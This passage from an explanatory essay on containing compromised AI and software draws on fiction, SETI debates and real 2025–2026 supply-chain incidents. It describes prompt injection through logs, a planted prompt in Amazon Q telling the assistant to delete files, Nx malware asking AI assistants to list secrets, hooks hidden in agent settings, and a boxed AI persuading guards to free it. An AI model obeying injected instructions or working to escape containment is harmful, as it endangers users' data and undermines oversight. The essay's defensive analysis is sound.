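Greg's mistake with the kill command is the most realistic thing in the book. He relied on the program's own response to judge whether it was gone. A program that hides from operators can also ignore its author, so silence could mean that the command had worked or that it had failed completely. He needed independent evidence, such as a check of the computers by the people who ran them. But that would have meant telling them what he had done, and he told nobody. Morris at least telephoned a friend, who sent out a warning, though it arrived late.

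The main obstacle to P-1's sentience would have been the telephone lines between its mainframes, not their memory. Greg's status command reports about 20,000 mainframes with 5,800 megabytes of memory between them, or 0.29 megabytes each. The magazine BYTE objected that Ryan expected too much of 1970s hardware, but that much memory would hold a small modern language model, whose 8 billion weights take up 4,000 megabytes at half a byte each. A model of that size typically has 32 layers, and it passes about 4,000 numbers from each layer to the next for every word or fragment of a word it produces. At 16 bits per number and 4,800 bits per second, a respectable speed for a line at the time, each transfer takes about 13 seconds, and 32 transfers take seven minutes. A P-1 built this way would have needed at least that long for each word or fragment it said to Greg, before counting the traffic among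 the hundreds of mainframes that would have to share each layer.

A program whose parts need to exchange a lot of data is therefore easier to contain than a worm whose copies can each work alone, because cutting a few links would cripple the program but only slow the worm. In the novel, the military traps P-1 in an underground government computer centre and destroys the antennas through which it tries to escape. P-1 then blows up the centre. But the military had contained only the site it knew about, and months later Greg's widow types P-1's name on a terminal at Waterloo and gets an answer.

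### "Contagion": the infected log

The *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "Contagion" first aired on 20 March 1989, less than five months after Morris's worm. One of its two writers, Beth Woods, was a computer technician at Paramount. According to DeCandido (2011), in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*, she had to explain computer viruses to the series' creator, Gene Roddenberry, before he would approve the script.

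The starship *Enterprise* answers a distress call from a sister ship, the *Yamato*. The *Yamato*'s systems are failing, and it has already lost an engineering team of 18. Its captain, Donald Varley, has been searching for the home of the Iconians, a legendary people. They lived in what is now the Neutral Zone, a border region that both his side and the rival Romulans are supposed to stay out of. Varley fears that ships of their class have a design fault. He turns down an offer to evacuate non-essential staff, and minutes later the *Yamato* explodes.

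Jean-Luc Picard, captain of the *Enterprise*, reads Varley's logs and learns that an alien probe scanned the *Yamato* shortly before the trouble began. His chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, rules out the design fault and realises that the probe inserted a program that rewrites the ship's computer. He warns the crew just in time for them to destroy a second probe heading for the *Enterprise*. But the crew had copied the *Yamato*'s log, and the program came with it. The *Enterprise* begins to fail in the same way. So does a nearby Romulan ship, whose crew, as TrekToday points out, had secretly intercepted the log during transmission.

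A log is unlikely to carry an infection on a conventional computer, because the computer does not normally run it as a program unless the software that opens it has a flaw. Infection through a log is much more realistic for an AI agent, because a model may treat a sentence in the log as an instruction. A firm that asks an agent to find out why another agent failed is giving it the logs most likely to contain the attack.

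The log contained the clue about the probe, so the crew had good reason to accept it, but they should have read it on a computer with no connection to the rest of the ship. They should also have sent no copies to anyone else. Forwarding it to headquarters with a request for help, as a conscientious crew might, could have infected headquarters too.

### Shutting down the Enterprise

Picard takes a small party down to the Iconian planet, where they find gateways that move people instantly to distant places. A control console infects Data, the android officer, and Worf, the security officer, carries him back through a gateway to the *Enterprise*. This does little further harm because the ship already has the same program, but bringing him aboard a clean ship would have been a serious mistake.

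Data shuts down so completely that La Forge takes him for dead. He then wakes up cured, remembering nothing since the console attacked him. Great Books Guy (2024), a blog, attributes his recovery to a self-correcting system that wards off incompatible programs. The recovery gives La Forge the idea of treating the ship the same way. He shuts the *Enterprise* down, purges its systems and restores them from protected archives made before the crew copied the log.

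La Forge's repair does more than restart the computer. A restart clears whatever is running but leaves the stored files alone, and this program had rewritten those, so a plain restart would probably have loaded it again. DeCandido complains that La Forge takes most of an hour to think of turning the computer off and on again, but a listener commenting at Mission Log, a *Star Trek* podcast, described the procedure more accurately by saying it sounds like restoring from a backup.

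La Forge can choose a safe backup because he knows when the infection arrived. Responders to a dormant implant often would not know this. Even a clean copy lacks everything that happened after it was made. Data loses some hours of memory, and a firm that restores its AI assistant's memory from a month-old copy loses a month of legitimate notes.

The episode is less convincing about how the archives survived. The program rewrites the rest of the ship's computer, but the writers just make these files "protected". Real protection would require keeping a copy offline, or on storage that the running system can read but cannot change. Michael Okuda, the show's graphic designer, liked the idea of an information weapon but said he would have expected a ship of that century to have better defences.

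Shutting everything down also means the crew must work without it for a while. La Forge says about 90% of the ship's functions happen independently, presumably without the crew's attention, and the medical staff are badly prepared to work without them. When the equipment fails, the ship's doctor has to explain to a colleague what a splint is. Organisations that hand routine work to AI agents could be similarly unprepared, and they will be slower to disconnect a compromised agent if nobody remembers how to do its job.

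### Giving the Romulans the cure

Picard destroys the Iconian base to keep its gateways from the Romulans, and escapes through one of them onto their ship. The ship is counting down to self-destruction, and its commander, Taris, can't stop it. The *Enterprise* crew beam Picard back. William Riker, his second in command, then sends La Forge's repair to Taris and takes the *Enterprise* away quickly in case the repair fails.

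Riker's choice to help the Romulan ship looks right even on selfish grounds, although that ship had threatened his own and had caught the infection by spying. Refusing would have left an armed ship about to blow up in a disputed border zone, with each side able to blame the other. The repair tells a rival something about how the *Enterprise* recovers from an attack, but very little. The advice to shut down and restore from a copy older than the intercepted message would not help anyone write such a program, and the Romulans already have the program itself.

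The crew eventually share the remedy but withhold the dangerous technology. MIT's team made a similar choice in 1988, when it described the worm but withheld the decompiled code. Sharing only the remedy is easier when the remedy, unlike a filter for a prompt worm, doesn't depend on the details of the attack.

Taris would have had good reason to distrust the message, because an adversary was telling her to switch off every system on her ship, including its weapons, in the middle of a confrontation. She had no time to check it and would lose the ship if she ignored it. Even MIT and Berkeley, which were on friendly terms, had trouble over the telephone, so organisations that may need to warn their rivals would do better to agree in advance on how to prove that a warning is genuine.

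### The ship without a network

The 2003 *Battlestar Galactica* miniseries, a remake of a 1978 television series, begins forty years after a truce between humans and the Cylons, robots that humans built. The Cylons break the truce with a nuclear attack. Most of the human fleet is helpless because malware that had been dormant in the military's network leaves it open to sabotage. Number Six, a Cylon agent who looks like a human woman, planted the malware after seducing the scientist Gaius Baltar and getting access codes from him.

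The *Galactica* escapes because nobody connected its computers to a network. It is an old warship about to become a museum, and its isolation has little to do with any precaution against this attack.

Of the defences in these stories, keeping computers off the network depends least on luck to stop a remote attack. It works before anyone has discovered the malware, and against unknown flaws. It doesn't keep out infected media or dishonest people. Conficker reached isolated computers on USB drives, and the *Galactica* has a Cylon agent among its crew. Isolation also removes the benefits of the network. An email assistant is useless without a connection, so a firm can apply the lesson only in part, by keeping its backups and emergency telephone list on something its agents cannot reach.

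Number Six got in through a person with legitimate access, which is more plausible than most fictional hacking. The aftermath is also plausible. Baltar tells nobody what he did, and the new president, unaware of it, appoints him as a scientific adviser. The person who knows most about the breach has a strong reason to hide it and can now influence the response. Investigators can reduce this risk by excluding anyone whose credentials the attacker used from decisions about the inquiry, and by storing access records where those people cannot edit them.

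### The hidden copy in *Network Effect*

Martha Wells's *Network Effect* (2020) belongs to a series narrated by Murderbot, a cyborg security guard that has disabled the module meant to control it. A transport ship attacks the expedition Murderbot is protecting, and Murderbot recognises the ship as that of a friend, an AI pilot called ART. Grey-skinned raiders control the ship, and ART is gone. Murderbot fights the raiders and then brings ART back with a code phrase ART had left for it.

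The hidden copy is good practice, because intruders who control a system can delete every backup that the system can access. At least one backup should be kept out of its reach. This also suits an AI better than it suits a starship, because a model's weights are just files, and two copies can be identical down to the last bit. Anyone who recorded a digital fingerprint of the original file, a short number calculated from its contents, can confirm that the copy hasn't changed. An agent's memory is harder to replace because it changes every day.

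The code phrase keeps the raiders from finding and using the copy, but it cannot show that the copy is clean. If ART had stored the copy after the intrusion began, Murderbot could have used the correct phrase and still restored a compromised pilot. Murderbot is right to deal with the raiders around the same time, because a restored AI might not have lasted long on a ship they still controlled.

Everybody then gives ART its old powers back rather quickly. When people in a contaminated colony later capture Murderbot, ART fires missiles at the colony and demands its friend's return. Matsuoka advises restoring an agent's rights gradually, with checks for reinfection, which would presumably have meant returning ART's missiles last.

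ART is also careless in how it calls for help. The raiders control its communications, so it persuades them to fetch Murderbot, supposedly as a weapon for them to use, while counting on Murderbot to defeat them. This gets a message past the raiders, but it also leads them to attack Murderbot's human companions without warning, and Murderbot is furious when it finds out.

### Alien machines and universal cures

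The least believable thing in "Contagion" is that the Iconian program runs at all. It works immediately on a Federation starship, a Romulan warship and an android, none of which the Iconians could have known. A real program needs a machine that can execute its instructions. Morris's worm could run on only two types of computer, and the Internet's other machines were safe from it even if they were poorly managed. Stories about messages from space, such as *A for Andromeda* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*, can avoid this problem by having the recipients get the alien program running.

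Language models weaken this natural protection. Two agents from rival companies may share no code, but both read English, so both can interpret the same hidden instruction, and an attacker no longer needs to know the make of the machine. The instruction won't necessarily work on both. Gadgil and colleagues found that models reacted differently to the same kind of planted rule, and an agent may lack the tool that the instruction calls for.

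"Contagion" also uses a single cure for every victim. This is partly justified, because restoring a whole system from an old copy removes an infection wherever it is, even if nobody understands it. But the Romulans need their own clean archives, which the *Enterprise* cannot supply, and Data recovers through a safeguard that neither ship has. The cure would also have failed if the crew had reopened the log on the restored ship, or if another probe had scanned the ship. The equivalent mistake with an office assistant would be to restore its memory but leave the malicious email in the mailbox.

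## A message from space that carries a program

An alien program written for an unfamiliar kind of computer could still run if people agreed to build that computer. Fiction writers have used this idea, and a few scientists have argued that reading a message from another civilisation could be dangerous. Nobody has confirmed such a message, so the threat is hypothetical. It is an extreme case because the sender would be unknown, the answer to any question might take centuries, and the message might contain an AI more capable than its readers.

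### *A for Andromeda*: plans for a computer

The cosmologist Fred Hoyle and the television writer John Elliot created *A for Andromeda*, a serial that the BBC first broadcast in 1961. In the story, a new British radio telescope picks up a signal from the Andromeda galaxy, and John Fleming, one of the telescope's designers, realises that it is a computer program. The message contains instructions for building an advanced computer, another program for that computer to run, and data for it to process. The government builds the machine at a military base in Scotland.

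Light from Andromeda takes about 2.5 million years to arrive, so the senders couldn't have known anything about humans or their computers. The machine can learn about humans once the scientists switch it on. It gives them instructions for making living cells and then a human embryo, which quickly grows into a woman they call Andromeda. She helps Britain shoot down foreign missiles and develops an enzyme that heals injured cells. Fleming becomes certain that the machine has its own aims, but the government now wants it for defence and industry, and takes away his access.

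This is a believable way for an untrusted system to gain power. The officials get something they want at each step, and they would lose the most by switching the machine off. Their secrecy also keeps out scientists who might have shared Fleming's doubts. Information leaks anyway, because Fleming's colleague Dennis Bridger sells it to a conglomerate called Intel (the real chip company was founded in 1968).

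Fleming destroys the computer with an axe, and Andromeda burns the stored copies of the message. The senders have stopped transmitting by then, so burning every copy should prevent anyone from rebuilding the machine, but in the sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough* (1962), Intel has built a duplicate in a small Middle Eastern country.

### *A Fire Upon the Deep*: warnings nobody can trust

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers from a human civilisation called Straumli Realm open an old data archive and wake a superintelligence, later known as the Blight. It slowly takes over their laboratory before they recognise the danger. They flee in two ships, and the Blight destroys one. It then takes over Straumli Realm and other civilisations, controlling minds as well as machines.

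The Blight can subvert any member of one species, the Skroderiders. Two Skroderiders belong to the crew sent to find the surviving ship, and their human companions learn of the weakness partway through the journey. Neither Skroderider has done anything wrong, but the discovery divides the crew. A firm might face a similar problem if it learned that the model running all its agents had a hidden flaw.

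Public warnings travel on a network like the Usenet discussion groups of the early 1990s. Some users call it the "Net of a Million Lies", and the Blight posts propaganda there. Other users claim that the Blight spreads through humans, and fanatics respond by destroying the largest human civilisation in the region. Digital signatures would be of limited help, because they show who sent a warning but not whether the Blight already controls the sender.

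The surviving ship carries a Countermeasure, which destroys the Blight by enlarging the part of the galaxy where advanced machines cannot work. As a result, thousands of civilisations collapse and trillions of people die. Disconnecting a network can also harm people the infection never reached, though on a smaller scale.

### Carrigan's call for quarantine

Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab in Illinois, brought the idea into the scholarly literature on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He set out his concerns in *Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?* (2006). *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (Centauri Dreams, 2006) quotes him as saying that a sender can transfer a lot of information cheaply at the speed of light, and that the message could easily be so large that its "underlying intent" would not be apparent.

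Carrigan assumed a link of about 100,000 bits per second. The small language model that P-1's mainframes could have stored takes up 4,000 megabytes, or 32 billion bits, and would need

32,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 320,000 seconds

to arrive, which is less than four days.

He also worried about SETI@home, a project that had sent telescope recordings to millions of volunteers' computers since 1999. According to a 2005 *Guardian* article reposted on the mailing list Information Security News, he thought this put the world's computers at risk. He wanted scientists to quarantine signals first. But the volunteers' software searched the recordings for patterns and did not run them as programs, so a hostile signal would have needed to exploit a flaw in that software.

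Schneier, a security specialist, called the idea the most bizarre example yet of a danger that belongs in a film, in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*. The SETI League publicised a paper by a critic named Leech, who found the fears unfounded. Carrigan had anticipated the main objection in an earlier paper, *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), which noted that some people considered the peculiarities of human computers an "impenetrable firewall" and suggested ways to test that belief.

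### Hippke and Learned's argument

Carrigan hoped to make signals from space safe, but Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that nobody can do so with certainty.

"Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible" makes an exception for simple messages. If the signal is a picture made of black and white dots, researchers can print it and study it on paper. Its meaning might still cause harm, for example if it threatened to blow up the Sun, but it could not infect a computer.

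A longer message would be impractical to read without a computer. It might contain large diagrams or algorithms, and the sender might have compressed it to save transmission time. Nobody can carry out billions of decompression steps by hand. Even TeX, the system many mathematicians use to typeset equations, is a full programming language, so a TeX document full of formulas could contain a virus.

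Inspecting the message first would not prove it safe. Hippke and Learned largely assert this, but Rice's theorem supports them. It implies that no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular harmful thing. People can prove that certain programs are safe, usually small ones written with the proof in mind. An AI's weights are much harder to check, because nobody can reliably predict a large model's behaviour by reading them.

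The remaining precaution is to isolate the computer. Hippke and Learned imagine a friendly message that includes a "galactic library", an AI that learns its readers' language. A government secretly runs it in a box on the Moon, with remotely controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. But running the AI is pointless unless somebody talks to it. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity, or promise to save a guard's dying daughter in return for a small favour. If the news leaked, a cult or even a majority of voters might demand its release. Restoring the computer from a protected copy, as the crew do in "Contagion", would not undo anything the AI had already persuaded someone to do.

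Hippke and Learned conclude that if the AI has any chance of escaping in each period, it will eventually escape, and that the worst result would be human extinction. A receiver who refuses to take any risk would therefore have to destroy a complex message.

In "Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible", Michael Hippke and John Learned don't recommend destroying a message from space. They think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read it. Universe Today reported that they advise vetting or decontaminating signals first, although the paper's title calls decontamination impossible.

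### Attacking a computer the sender has never seen

The security company F-Secure mocked Carrigan's warning by imagining a civilisation 25 light-years away that received television broadcasts from 1955 in 1980 and immediately sent back a virus. The virus would arrive in 2005, so the senders would have had to predict that year's computers from 50-year-old television. A sender's information about Earth, measured in years, is twice as old when the message arrives as the distance in light-years. *Keeping Watch for Interstellar Computer Viruses* (David, 2003) reports Carrigan's point that early broadcasts had already reached about 400 stars. Somebody there might know that humans exist, but early television programmes do not explain how a processor works.

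The objection is strong against an ordinary virus but weaker if the message defines its own simple programming language and people write software to run it. The alien program would then run, but it could reach the rest of the machine only through a flaw in software its author had never seen. A fixed program would have almost no chance of finding one. An AI that could experiment might have a better chance, and it could also try to persuade its operators to give it access.

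Human language is a more promising route for a distant attacker. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) expects researchers to rely heavily on machine learning to decode a signal. If they used a language model, it might follow a hidden instruction in English, which the sender could have learned from television broadcasts. English also changes much more slowly than computers do. The sender would have to guess that humans would build machines that follow written instructions, which seems unlikely but not absurd. The researchers could limit the damage by giving the model that reads the signal no tools, credentials or network connection.

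### How much uncertainty is acceptable

Nobody can be certain that ordinary software is safe either, and people run it every day. But a program from space could cause a larger loss.

The claim that the AI will eventually escape also depends on running it indefinitely. If the chance of escape were 1% each year, the total chance over a century would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

but over five years it would be only about 5%. If better precautions halved the yearly chance every year, the total would never exceed 2%, however long the experiment lasted. These figures are invented, and an AI that was learning about its guards might instead make escape more likely each year. Hippke and Learned's statement that even well-designed boxes are useless relies mainly on theoretical work, not on trials with a superhuman AI.

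Researchers could also read a message without running its code. Once they understood how the sender compressed the data, they could write their own decompression program, and they could display equations with software much simpler than TeX. They would need to run the sender's code only if they wanted to see what it did. The argument for destroying a message is therefore fairly weak if it contains an encyclopedia and strongest if it contains an AI, because an AI's weights are of little use until somebody runs them.

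Even then, the decision depends on how one counts the losses. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so a likely cure might justify that risk if only people now alive count. The risk would be much harder to justify if the losses included everyone who would otherwise be born. Researchers could also keep the recording and wait until they were better at inspecting AI systems, provided nobody else ran it first.

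### A signal that anyone can record

Hippke and Learned acknowledge that containment might work if a message arrived once, at one place. If the message repeated, they write, containment would be impossible because even amateurs might receive it. Astronomers would also have trouble confirming a signal in secret, since they need other observatories to observe the same source.

The other recipients might include companies. Garrett points out that some have powerful computers, AI and even networks of ground stations, with no duty to disclose what they find. Suppose ten groups had the recording and each had an independent 10% chance of running the program. The chance that at least one would do so is

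1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If one group destroyed its own copy, this would fall only to 61%, and the group could no longer study the program and warn the others. An embargo would also fail, because anyone with a suitable telescope could point it at the right part of the sky and find the message again.

Garrett also describes a dispute over secrecy. Wisian and Traphagan argued that governments might try to monopolise contact with an alien civilisation, and they recommended security measures at SETI observatories. Wright, Haramia and Swiney replied that a monopoly was unlikely and that sharing data offered better protection. Garrett also favours openness, but notes that governments and companies could still race to decode and exploit a message they all had. Anyone who stopped to check whether the program was safe would be at a disadvantage in that race.

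### The 2026 principles

The International Academy of Astronautics, an independent body based in Paris, adopted its first principles for handling a detection in 1989 and revised them in 2010. The latest version, the *Declaration of Principles* (2026), is dated 1 June and asks discoverers to verify a signal first, ideally with several observatories. They should then promptly report it, including "any detected information content", to the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. They should share the data and store it in at least two places.

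The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that the update had involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. That seems to be the number of people invited to comment. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) write in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited over 350 people to comment on a draft in August 2025 and received 30 responses to the main form, most of them favourable.

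The principles contain nothing specific about malicious code. They call for "precautionary protocols" to protect the evidence, but not for measures to protect computers from it. Astronomers following them could distribute a signal before anyone knew it contained a program. In an exercise called *A Sign in Space*, thousands of volunteers extracted a simulated alien message within days, but decoding the image inside it took another year. Garrett, who chairs the Academy's SETI committee and led the update, accepts that nobody can take such material back once it has spread, but he still thinks secrecy is riskier.

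The discoverer may not know the principles. In *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, Garrett expects that the discoverer will probably be an astronomer looking for something else. The principles are also voluntary.

The Academy asks that nobody reply to a confirmed signal before international consultations. That request does not clearly cover talking to an AI that arrived in the message, although doing so could be more dangerous than replying. A radio reply would take years to reach even the nearest star, whereas an AI running on Earth could answer at once. The Academy could also ask for consultations before anyone runs a program found in a signal. Astronomers could then share their recordings freely, though a company with its own antenna could ignore the request.

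## Malicious packages and model files

AI developers build software from parts that other people publish, so they run strangers' code every day, usually without reading it. Attackers have reached real AI systems and the tools around them through these parts, often without having to fool a model.

These parts come as packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. One package often requires dozens of others, which the installer fetches automatically, and many packages can run a script during installation. A malicious release can therefore run on thousands of machines whose owners have never heard of the package.

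### Model files that run code

Python's standard way of saving an object to a file is called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call almost any function on the computer because some objects cannot be rebuilt otherwise. An attacker can therefore publish a model in a pickle file that runs system commands while it loads. The model may still work normally afterwards.

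Safetensors, a format developed by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stores a model's numbers without executable instructions. The file has a short header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Loading the file copies the numbers into memory, so it should not run any code unless the loading software has a flaw. The format can't show whether someone has trained a backdoor into the numbers. Some models also come with Python scripts, and a user who agrees to run them loses most of the format's protection.

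PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, kept pickle but restricted it. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default rebuilt only approved kinds of object. A few months later, its developers disclosed that in older versions a malicious file could run code even in this restricted mode.

Scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and flag dangerous ones. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had missed. The attacker had compressed the files in an unusual way and broken them partway through. The scanner stopped with an error, but Python runs instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the break. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of hearing about them.

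By April 2025 another company, Protect AI, had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories (project folders) and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious, or about

51,700 ÷ 1,410,000 ≈ 3.7%

if each model had its own repository. This counts warnings, and many flagged files are probably just unusual. A year earlier the security company JFrog had found about 100 models on the site that carried malicious code. The known attacks through model files have been small compared with those through packages.

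### Amazon Q: a destructive prompt in an official release

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant with an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). In July 2025, when programmers had installed the extension nearly a million times, an outsider added a malicious prompt to its public source code. The outsider could do this because an access token in the project's automated build system had too many permissions. Amazon then released the change in version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

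The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error kept the prompt from running and that no customer lost anything. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the attack was meant as a warning. If that is true, customers were spared because the attacker held back, rather than because of an accidental error.

Amazon learned of the problem from outside researchers on 23 July. It revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also took the bad version off the public list of releases without explaining why. Its security bulletin has the same date as 404 Media's story.

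### Nx: malware that asked an AI assistant for help

A month later, attackers compromised Nx, a tool with more than 3.5 million downloads a week that developers use to build large software projects. *Malicious code in nx (npm)*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, reproduces the Nx team's advisory, including its timeline in Eastern time.

On 21 August 2025 the team added an automatic check on the titles of proposed code changes. A specially written title could make the server run commands, and the check had more permissions than it needed. That night, someone pointed out the flaw publicly on X. The team saw the post more than 16 hours later and removed the check from the main version of the code, but old branches still contained it. On 24 August an attacker used one of those branches to steal the token the team used to publish its packages.

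The first malicious versions appeared at 6:32 p.m. on 26 August. Their installation script collected passwords and keys and posted them to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. It also looked for AI assistants such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini, and asked them to list files likely to contain secrets. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, called this the first documented malware to use AI command-line tools in this way. An ordinary program can list files too, so using the assistants probably added little, except that security software might find the search harder to recognise.

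Some victims did not use Nx in any of their projects. An editor extension called Nx Console downloaded the newest version of Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to compromise them.

A user reported the malware on GitHub at 8:30 p.m. The team didn't notice the report for almost an hour and a half, and npm removed the main packages at 10:44 p.m. In *S1ngularity*, the company's own review, Strumpflohner puts the exposure at four hours, while Kurmi puts it at just over five. Neither figure covers two smaller packages that stayed available until 6:20 the next morning, nearly 12 hours after their release.

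The team published its advisory at 1:53 a.m. and soon began contacting affected users. At about 5 a.m. GitHub started hiding the repositories that held the stolen data. This was sensible, but some of the repositories had already been public for hours, and hiding them made it harder for victims to see what they had lost. In its advisory, the team told victims to ask GitHub for a copy. Attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

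### Shai-Hulud: packages that infected other packages

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud automated the use of stolen tokens to infect more npm packages. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how it worked. The malware searched an infected machine for credentials to GitHub and the big cloud services, sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public repository. It then logged in to npm as the victim, added itself to the victim's packages and released new versions of them.

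The worm could spread only through victims with permission to publish packages, so revoking publishing tokens would have slowed it far more than cleaning the same number of machines at random.

CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) dates public disclosure by the security company Socket to 15 September and lists packages from CrowdStrike, another security company, among those compromised. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces the outbreak to the package @ctrl/tinycolor and reports over 180 compromised packages. CISA reported more than 500 on the same day, 23 September, so the Singapore agency may have been using an older count.

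The worm had been public knowledge for eight days when CISA issued its alert, but the alert was still useful for the clean-up. It told organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately, search their stored copies of packages, and go back to known safe releases from before 16 September. Some releases from before that date could also be infected, because the worm was already spreading on the 15th.

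Version 2.0 followed in late November. BeyondMachines lists packages from Zapier, PostHog and Postman among the hundreds affected, and links the attack directly to the Nx theft in August. The link is possible, but it would not identify the attacker, because the Nx malware had left its victims' credentials in public, where anyone could copy them.

### LiteLLM: keys to many models at once

LiteLLM lets developers reach models from many companies through one interface, so machines that run it often hold keys to several AI services. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used, and through it got a token for publishing LiteLLM.

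On 24 March 2026 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. The malware stole cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. Trend Micro reports that people noticed it because a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash the machine. People noticed the Morris worm in much the same way.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable. People normally install all versions of LiteLLM together about 1,700 times a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would have meant

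119,000 ÷ 40 ≈ 3,000

a minute for the two bad versions alone. The first report also reached PyPI only after 79 minutes. Over the longer period, the rate comes to roughly 780 a minute, which agrees with PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations simply fetched the newest version.

Customers using LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were not affected because the image specified an exact older version. For other users, the maintainers published scripts to find affected machines. They also held a public meeting, hired the security company Mandiant and stopped all releases until 30 March, when they published a new version through a rebuilt release system. The maintainers compared earlier releases with the public source code and found no malicious code in them.

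### Mini Shai-Hulud: malware in the agent's settings

heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that a campaign the attackers called Mini Shai-Hulud began on 29 April 2026 with packages related to the software company SAP. On 11 May it reached TanStack, which makes widely used components for web applications.

TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how the attacker got in. An outsider proposed a code change, and an automatic test ran it on TanStack's build server. The code left doctored files in a cache that later jobs reuse to save time. The outsider then erased the visible change and closed the proposal. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted someone else's unrelated fix, and the release job loaded the doctored files. The malware took a temporary publishing credential from the server's memory and released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in two bursts about six minutes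 apart.

TanStack was already using trusted publishing, which Nx had adopted after its own attack and PyPI had been recommending. Under this system, a project stores no permanent publishing token, and the registry accepts releases from the project's build job. This prevents the kind of theft that Nx suffered, but it could not stop malware running inside the approved job.

The malicious commit (a recorded code change) used the name "claude" and a made-up email address, perhaps because reviewers are used to seeing AI-written changes. An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first malicious release. TanStack says the attack was caught this quickly partly by luck, because the malware broke the project's tests and so was easy to notice.

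By the next day the worm had reached at least 169 packages on npm and PyPI, according to security companies' counts reported in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). They included guardrails-ai, which developers use to check model outputs, and packages from the AI company Mistral. Another wave on 19 May used one stolen maintainer account to release malicious versions of about 323 packages.

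Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* found that the malware also added hooks to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code. A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. The harness runs the hook, so the malware doesn't have to deceive the model, which may never see it. Deleting the bad package leaves the hook in place, and the next session starts the malware again. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* calls this the first real supply chain attack designed to persist through coding-agent sessions. Like Kurmi's claim about Nx, the claim that this attack was the first comes from a company that sells security products.

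### Removing the package is the easy part

Registries can block a malicious package within minutes of deciding to act, but their own rules sometimes delay removal. To keep other people's software from breaking, npm does not let maintainers delete a package that others depend on. TanStack therefore could not withdraw most of its malicious versions, which stayed available for hours while it waited for npm's staff. Even after a registry blocks a package, copies remain in companies' internal registries and on programmers' disks.

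Stolen credentials are more urgent. A build machine at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, ran the TanStack malware within about a minute of the first release. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that staff replaced the credentials they thought the malware had taken but missed one. An attacker used it 60 hours after the infection, then copied all the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

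This time the company stopped all non-critical code changes for eight days and checked 1,200 repositories. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the software delivered to users. The company also suspended every GitHub application and replaced or suspended every credential the attacker might have reached, which took about 28 hours. If it had done this on 11 May, it would have finished more than a day before the attacker used the missed credential. A firm whose AI agent runs a malicious package should therefore revoke every credential the agent could reach, without waiting to find out what the attacker took.

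Revoking a stolen token can be dangerous while the infected machine is still on. NewMaxx reports that Mini Shai-Hulud could wipe a machine when its owner revoked a stolen token. heise online relays Socket's advice to replace all secrets immediately, starting with npm tokens. An owner can avoid the wipe and still follow this advice by shutting down the infected machine first, then revoking the tokens from a clean one.

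The machine then needs rebuilding, because all of these attacks could leave files or changes outside the package. The Nx malware added a command that tried to shut the computer down to the files that run whenever a programmer opens a terminal. One of the bad LiteLLM versions installed a file that Python runs every time it starts. Restoring old editor and agent settings from a backup can reinfect even a rebuilt machine with Mini Shai-Hulud. Responders should read those settings in a plain text viewer before starting the agent, since starting it could run the malware's hook in them.

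PyPI recommends refusing any package version less than, say, three days old. The table shows how much difference the delay could have made.

| Incident | Who noticed | Time to first report | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Outside researchers | About 6 days | 6 to 7 days |
| Nx | A user | 1 hour 58 minutes | 4 hours 12 minutes for most packages, nearly 12 hours for two |
| LiteLLM | Users | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
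| TanStack | An outside researcher | About 30 minutes | Hours, for most packages |

A three-day wait would have protected users from every attack in the table except the one on Amazon Q. If everybody waited, security companies would still find some malware, because they examine new packages whether or not anyone has installed them. Other malware might go unnoticed, since the LiteLLM malware was noticed when it crashed people's machines. Waiting also delays fixes for known flaws, so PyPI wants users to make an exception for security updates.

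### Prompt, late and quiet notices

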